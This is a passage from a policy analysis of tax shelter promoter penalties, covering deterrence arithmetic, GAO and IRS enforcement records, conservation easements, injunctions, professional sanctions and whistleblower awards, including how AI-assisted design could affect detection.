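| All the fees (UK) | $10 million | $2 million | 100% |
| Three times the fees (Australia) | $30 million | $6 million | 33% |
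| Five times the fees | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |

Private lawsuits narrow the gap between the firm's fees and its expected penalties. If the IRS found all 40 clients and they recovered their full $34 million in fees and penalties from the firm, its total bill under US law would be $39 million. If the chance of that is 20 percent, the expected bill is $7.8 million, which is still less than the fees. Delay lowers it further, because at 5 percent interest a penalty paid ten years after the sale is worth 61 cents on the dollar at the time of sale. BDO Seidman, for example, settled in 2012 over shelters it had begun selling in 1999.

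### Basing the penalty on the harm

A legislature could base the penalty on the lost tax instead of the fees. With a 20 percent chance of being caught, the firm would face an expected penalty equal to the $120 million in lost tax if the penalty were $600 million ($120 million divided by 0.2). This is somewhat too high if catching the firm also lets the IRS recover the tax from every client. The treasury then loses the $120 million only in the 80 percent of cases when the firm isn't caught, so its average loss is $96 million and the matching penalty is $480 million ($96 million divided by 0.2).

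Few firms could pay either amount. A firm with $20 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so with a 20 percent chance of being caught, its average loss is at most $4 million, however large the fine. That average loss could match its $10 million in fees only if the firm had at least $50 million in assets. The firm can also distribute the fees to its partners before an IRS audit. One remedy would be to require firms that sell the same plan to several clients to leave their fees in escrow until the usual three-year audit period has passed.

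Proportionality also limits how large a penalty can be. In 2004 Congress introduced large fixed penalties for taxpayers who did not disclose certain transactions. Many small businesses received penalties larger than the tax benefits they gained, according to GAO's *Abusive Tax Avoidance Transactions* (2011). Congress lowered the amounts in 2010, and the IRS had to adjust 898 closed cases. A $600 million penalty on a firm that earned $10 million would probably meet the same resistance, especially if nobody at the firm had known the scheme would fail.

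### Cheaper schemes and more versions

Suppose the firm spends $3 million designing and reviewing its scheme. A penalty of 3.5 times the fees would then be enough to deter it, because an average penalty of $7 million would take all the remaining profit. If an AI system cuts the cost to almost nothing, the necessary penalty goes back up to five times the fees. Cheap design also makes small schemes worthwhile. Nobody would spend $3 million on a product that might bring in $1 million, but an AI system could produce dozens of such products.

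Producing many versions has a larger effect, because it can lower the chance of detection. The IRS often discovers a scheme by auditing one client and then tracing the others. Suppose each of the 40 clients has a 0.56 percent chance of an audit that exposes the scheme. If one such audit leads the IRS to all the other clients, the chance of catching the firm is 1 − (1 − 0.0056)<sup>40</sup>, or about 20 percent. The table shows what happens if the firm sells several versions and the IRS cannot connect them.

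| Versions | Clients for each | Chance of detecting each version | Average penalty at half the fees | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20% | $1 million | 5 times the fees |
| 8 | 5 | 2.8% | $138,000 | 36 times the fees |
| 40 | 1 | 0.56% | $28,000 | 180 times the fees |

No legislature is likely to adopt a penalty of 180 times the fees. Requiring the firm to hand over its client list does more to deter, because it restores the link between the versions and brings the necessary penalty back towards five times the fees.

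A penalty based only on fees also fails if a firm gives its schemes away to win clients' audit or investment business. The penalty therefore needs a minimum set as a percentage, even a small one, of the tax the clients avoided.

### What the IRS has assessed and collected

The US record suggests that a 20 percent chance of being caught is too high an estimate. The IRS estimated that between 11,000 and 15,000 promoters were active in 2004. From 2006 to 2010, its division for small businesses and the self-employed closed 1,466 promoter investigations, and 561 led to a penalty, an injunction or both. Those 561 cases average about 112 a year, or roughly 1 percent of the promoters at most. At that rate, the chance of being caught over five years would be about 5 percent, and the penalty would have to be 20 times the fees to deter. This is a very rough figure, because the estimate included people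 selling frivolous anti-tax arguments and another division also pursued promoters.

The other 905 investigations, or 62 percent, ended with neither a penalty nor an injunction. GAO was able to examine the reasons in 97 such cases that closed in 2009. In more than 65 percent of those, either the person was not actively promoting a scheme or the IRS could not get enough evidence. IRS officials reasonably replied that they often cannot tell whether a lead is good without some field work.

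An assessed penalty may also go unpaid. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1988) examined three IRS districts that had assessed about $39.9 million in penalties connected with abusive tax shelters between 1982 and 1986. By the end of 1986, they had collected $1.9 million, or 4.7 percent. They may have collected more later, but if the firm in the example paid at that rate, its average penalty would fall from $1 million to $47,000.

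The promoter penalty was then 20 percent of gross income. In nine cases with usable figures, promoters kept about $54 million in total after paying it, and each kept at least 78 percent of what it had taken in. GAO urged Congress to raise the rate significantly and warned that anything short of 100 percent might still leave a profit. Congress responded in 1989 by capping the penalty at $1,000 per sale, and that cap still applied when KPMG sold BLIPS. GAO recorded its recommendation as implemented, although the change sharply cut the penalty for anyone selling expensive shelters. By 2003 Senator Carl Levin was calling the $1,000 fine a "parking ticket", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*.

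After Congress raised the penalty to half of gross income in 2004, IRS promoter penalties rose from 15 worth $6 million in fiscal year 2004 to 140 worth $55 million in 2009. The six-year total was $239 million. KPMG alone paid $456 million in its 2005 settlement, nearly four times the $124 million it reported earning from the tax shelters FLIP, OPIS, BLIPS and SC2. Even a payment that large removes the expected gain only if the chance of having to make it is above 27 percent.

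More recent figures are no more encouraging. GAO's *Abusive Tax Schemes* (2022) reports that promoter investigations led to $47 million in penalties in fiscal year 2021 and $71 million in 2022. Both figures are for penalties assessed, not collected. The IRS set up an Office of Promoter Investigations in 2021 but had not finished deciding how to measure its results and had found no newer estimate of the number of promoters.

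Individual penalties can be small. In June 2026, an appeals court upheld $36,000 in penalties against a lawyer who had objected that the IRS based them on his legal fees (Bloomberg Tax, *U.S. Appeals Court Upholds Promoter Penalty Assessment Based on Issue Preclusion*, 2026). At the 50 percent rate, a promoter who pays $36,000 keeps $36,000 in fees. Penalties can also come very late. In February 2026, a Texas court upheld them against the estate of an art consultant whose clients had donated art at inflated values (Bloomberg Tax, *U.S. District Court Upholds IRS Penalties Against Estate*, 2026).

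The IRS has sometimes weakened its own cases. Its agents need a manager's written approval before they assert many penalties, so that they cannot threaten penalties to gain leverage in negotiations. Unzeitig (2026), in *TIGTA Report Reveals $68 Million in Backdated IRS Penalty Approvals*, describes an inspector's finding that officials had backdated several approvals, and considers their discipline relatively minor. If a court throws out a penalty because its approval was backdated, the penalty deters no more than if the IRS had never found the scheme.

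### Why mass marketing declined after 2000

Nobody has a reliable count of shelter users before and after the 2004 penalty increase. The best evidence is from tax experts, including former senior IRS officials, whom GAO interviewed for its 2011 report. They agreed that large accounting and law firms were selling fewer mass-marketed shelters, but disagreed about how much sales had fallen. One said the battle was "more won than not." IRS officials thought smaller promoters had taken over, selling offshore schemes tailored more closely to each buyer.

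Disclosures of listed transactions also fell, from about 6,100 in 2007 to 1,300 in 2009. This is weak evidence, because the IRS changed how it counted disclosures in 2008 and could not know how many taxpayers had failed to file.

The higher penalty probably did not start the decline, because KPMG stopped selling BLIPS in 2000 and SC2 in 2001, at least three years before the increase. By then the IRS had listed BLIPS, and clients soon began to sue. The Senate hearings followed in 2003 and KPMG's settlement in 2005. The higher penalty may have helped keep large firms out of the business afterwards, but so may the prosecutions, lawsuits and wider disclosure duties.

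An earlier episode isolates the effect of changing the tax rules somewhat better. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed several of the tax benefits that shelters depended on and stopped most investors from setting shelter losses against their salaries. The promoter penalty stayed at 20 percent until the end of 1989. According to GAO, shelter registrations fell from about 14,000 in 1985 to about 3,000 in 1988. Many registered shelters were lawful, and some promoters may have stopped registering. Even so, registrations fell by almost four fifths while the penalty stayed the same, which suggests that the tax changes had a large effect.

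### Conservation easements

Mass marketing returned in the 2010s with syndicated conservation easements. A landowner who permanently gives up the right to build on land can deduct the loss in its value as a charitable gift. In the abusive version, a promoter puts land into a partnership, sells shares to investors and gets an appraiser to exaggerate what the land would be worth to a developer. The investors divide the inflated deduction. IRS's *Conservation easements* repeats a comparison of these deals to a "Dollar Machine", because promoters promised investors two dollars back from the government for every dollar they paid.

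The Tax Court has allowed about 6 percent of the claimed deductions on average and added a 40 percent penalty. Suppose an investor pays $100 and saves $200 in tax. If the IRS challenges the deduction and wins on those terms, the investor repays $188 and owes a $75 penalty, for a total loss of $163. If the IRS doesn't challenge the deduction, the investor gains $100. Before interest and legal costs, the investment pays off on average if the chance of losing to the IRS is below 38 percent.

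The promoter penalty did not prevent this boom, even though it was already half of gross income throughout. In December 2016 the IRS issued a notice naming the deals as listed transactions, but promoters kept selling them, and in 2022 the Tax Court set the notice aside on procedural grounds. Courts ruled against individual deductions years after the sales, and those rulings affected investors before promoters.

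Prosecutions led to heavier penalties. Several accountants who promoted the deals pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy, as Rood notes. In January 2024 a federal judge in Georgia sentenced two leading promoters, Jack Fisher and James Sinnott, to 25 and 23 years in prison. By then Congress had changed the tax rule. Since the end of 2022, investors in such partnerships generally get no deduction if it would exceed two and a half times what they invested. This limit removes most of the profit from the deal without anyone having to prove what the promoter knew.

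The new rule does not remove the backlog of old cases. *The IRS's "New" Syndicated Conservation Easement Settlement Offer* (O'Bannon, 2026) discusses another attempt by the IRS to settle with investors. The rule also covers only easements, so promoters can look for another asset that is hard to value.

### The shelter market in 2026

Former IRS commissioner Danny Werfel described a technology scheme in which investors expect to deduct five times what they paid. Federal Tax Procedure's *Déjà vu All Over Again* (2026) comments on a news report about a strategy of this kind. If the report is accurate, the strategy resembles earlier shelters that probably overvalued donated property, from art schemes in the 1970s to conservation easements. Bloomberg Tax reported that Senate Finance Committee staff were reviewing a whistleblower's complaint about an alleged scheme involving charitable deductions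 and had not yet taken any action.

Other products had no legal basis. A Minnesota wealth advisory firm sold tens of millions of dollars in "sovereign tribal tax credits", which the Treasury says do not exist, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Wyden Presses Promoter of Nonexistent Tribal Credits for Details* (2026). Senate Democrats said the credits were under criminal investigation.

Werfel connects the boom with the decline in IRS staff. Writing for Bloomberg Government, he compares promoters to drivers who speed up once they have passed a police car. He saw the same behavior with a pandemic tax credit for employers. Promoters sold it to businesses that did not qualify, and most of the promoters had disappeared by the time the IRS tried to recover the money, so the businesses had to repay it with penalties. In the formula, having fewer staff lowers p, and a promoter's disappearance lowers it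 further. Werfel expects the IRS's growing use of AI to raise p again, possibly soon enough to catch people who are buying shelters now.

Neither the United Kingdom nor Australia yet provides a clear test of whether higher penalties deter. In the United Kingdom, HMRC penalises enablers long after the schemes are sold. In Australia, the Federal Court ordered Paul Bogiatto and his companies to pay A$22.68 million in 2021 for promoting research tax schemes, but the old limits applied to that case and to most of *Perez*. The much higher maximum from 2024 has had little time to affect behaviour.

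### Stopping the sales

An injunction's effect does not depend on how much money the promoter has. If the firm in the example sells to its 40 clients evenly over a year and a court stops it after six months, 20 clients never buy and the treasury keeps $60 million, which is more than any later fine on the firm would achieve. The experts GAO interviewed in 2011 doubted that penalties deter people who are willing to risk them, but GAO considered an injunction clearly valuable when it stopped a promotion.

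Someone has to check that promoters obey the orders against them. In 1988 GAO found that the IRS had no system for doing this, although some promoters had violated their orders. An order against an AI-assisted firm also has to cover substantially similar schemes. If it bans only the seven steps of one plan, the firm can ask the AI to add an eighth step and start again.

Repaying fees is a useful minimum penalty, but it only puts the firm back where it began, and only if the firm is caught. If the chance of being caught is 20 percent, a firm that earned $10 million in fees repays $2 million on average. Repayment can still matter for fairness, since a firm should not keep the money it earned from a failed scheme.

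### Sanctions on individuals

Losing a licence can deter a professional more than any realistic fine. Suppose the partner in the example receives $500,000 of the fees and otherwise earns $600,000 a year. The US promoter penalty takes half of the $500,000, so with a 20 percent chance of being imposed, it costs the partner $50,000 on average. A five-year ban costs $3 million if the partner cannot find other paid work. At the same 20 percent chance, that averages $600,000, which is more than the partner gained. The ban is weaker against someone about to retire, and it has no effect on a promoter who never had a licence.

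Deterrence also requires the disciplinary body to know about the case. The IRS's promoter office can refer advisers to the Office of Professional Responsibility, according to the IRS's *Office of Promoter Investigations at a glance*. In the late 2000s, however, the disciplinary office was unaware of many licensed practitioners whom the IRS or the courts had already sanctioned over tax shelters. Automatically referring advisers after every promoter penalty would be an inexpensive improvement.

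Prison frightens people who could escape a fine by hiding their money or letting a company go bankrupt. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and their cases take a long time. The IRS's *Tax shelter promoters plead guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States* (2026) describes a man who promoted an abusive trust scheme from 2017 to 2025 before pleading guilty in 2026. In Caplin & Drysdale's *Bloomberg Law Quotes Carolyn Schenck on Promoter Enforcement*, Schenck, a former IRS lawyer, argues that promoters thrive in the gaps between civil and criminal enforcement.

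Prosecutors still bring many tax cases. *Nationwide Enforcement Surge Uncovers $490 Million in Tax Fraud* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on 76 defendants in one national operation, although the operation covered tax fraud in general. The threat of prison is weakest when a partner sincerely believes a fluent but wrong analysis, a situation that AI makes more likely. A ban or suspension for failing to review the plan properly suits that partner better because it does not require proof of intent.

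### Paying people to report schemes

Whistleblower awards raise the chance of detection rather than the penalty. In large cases, the IRS generally pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of what it collects because of their information. If it recovered all $120 million in the example, an employee who reported the scheme could receive between $18 million and $36 million, far more than the firm earned. If such awards raised the chance of catching the firm from 20 to 50 percent, a penalty of twice the fees would deter it as well as a penalty of five times the fees does at 20 percent.

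One employee of a foreign bank gave the IRS information that eventually led it to collect billions of dollars, according to GAO. But only about a tenth of the agency's leads on promoters and return preparers over the ten years to 2022 came from outside it. The IRS could make reporting easier, since GAO found eight reporting forms and few instructions on which to use.

AI may reduce the number of people who could report a scheme. At KPMG, dozens of reviewers, salespeople and bankers knew how the BLIPS tax shelter worked, and several had doubts about it. A partner who works alone with an AI system has no colleagues who could report a scheme. This makes written records and disclosure more important, and it is another reason to require a second person to read a plan before a firm sells it widely.

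### Keeping sound advice affordable

A penalty strong enough to stop the firm in the example could also deter careful advisers. Suppose an adviser charges $20,000 for an opinion on an unusual but lawful position with a 60 percent chance of success if challenged. If the IRS challenges one in five such positions, this one has an 8 percent chance of being challenged and losing. A penalty of five times the fee for every lost position would cost the adviser $8,000 on average, or 40 percent of the fee, even though the adviser had judged the odds correctly. Many advisers would raise their prices or refuse the work.

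As with strict liability, legislators should therefore reserve large multiples for firms that sell substantially the same abusive plan to several clients. They could set the penalty at three times the fees, with a minimum linked to the lost tax, and use client lists and whistleblower awards to try to raise the chance of detection to one in three. If they succeeded, the expected penalty for the firm in the example would equal the fees it earned.

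For one-off advice, the present penalty of half the income from the advice is probably enough if it applies only to advisers who were at fault. A careful adviser then pays nothing when a reasonable position loses. A careless adviser who earned $20,000 may owe only $10,000, but a suspension would cost far more than the fee.
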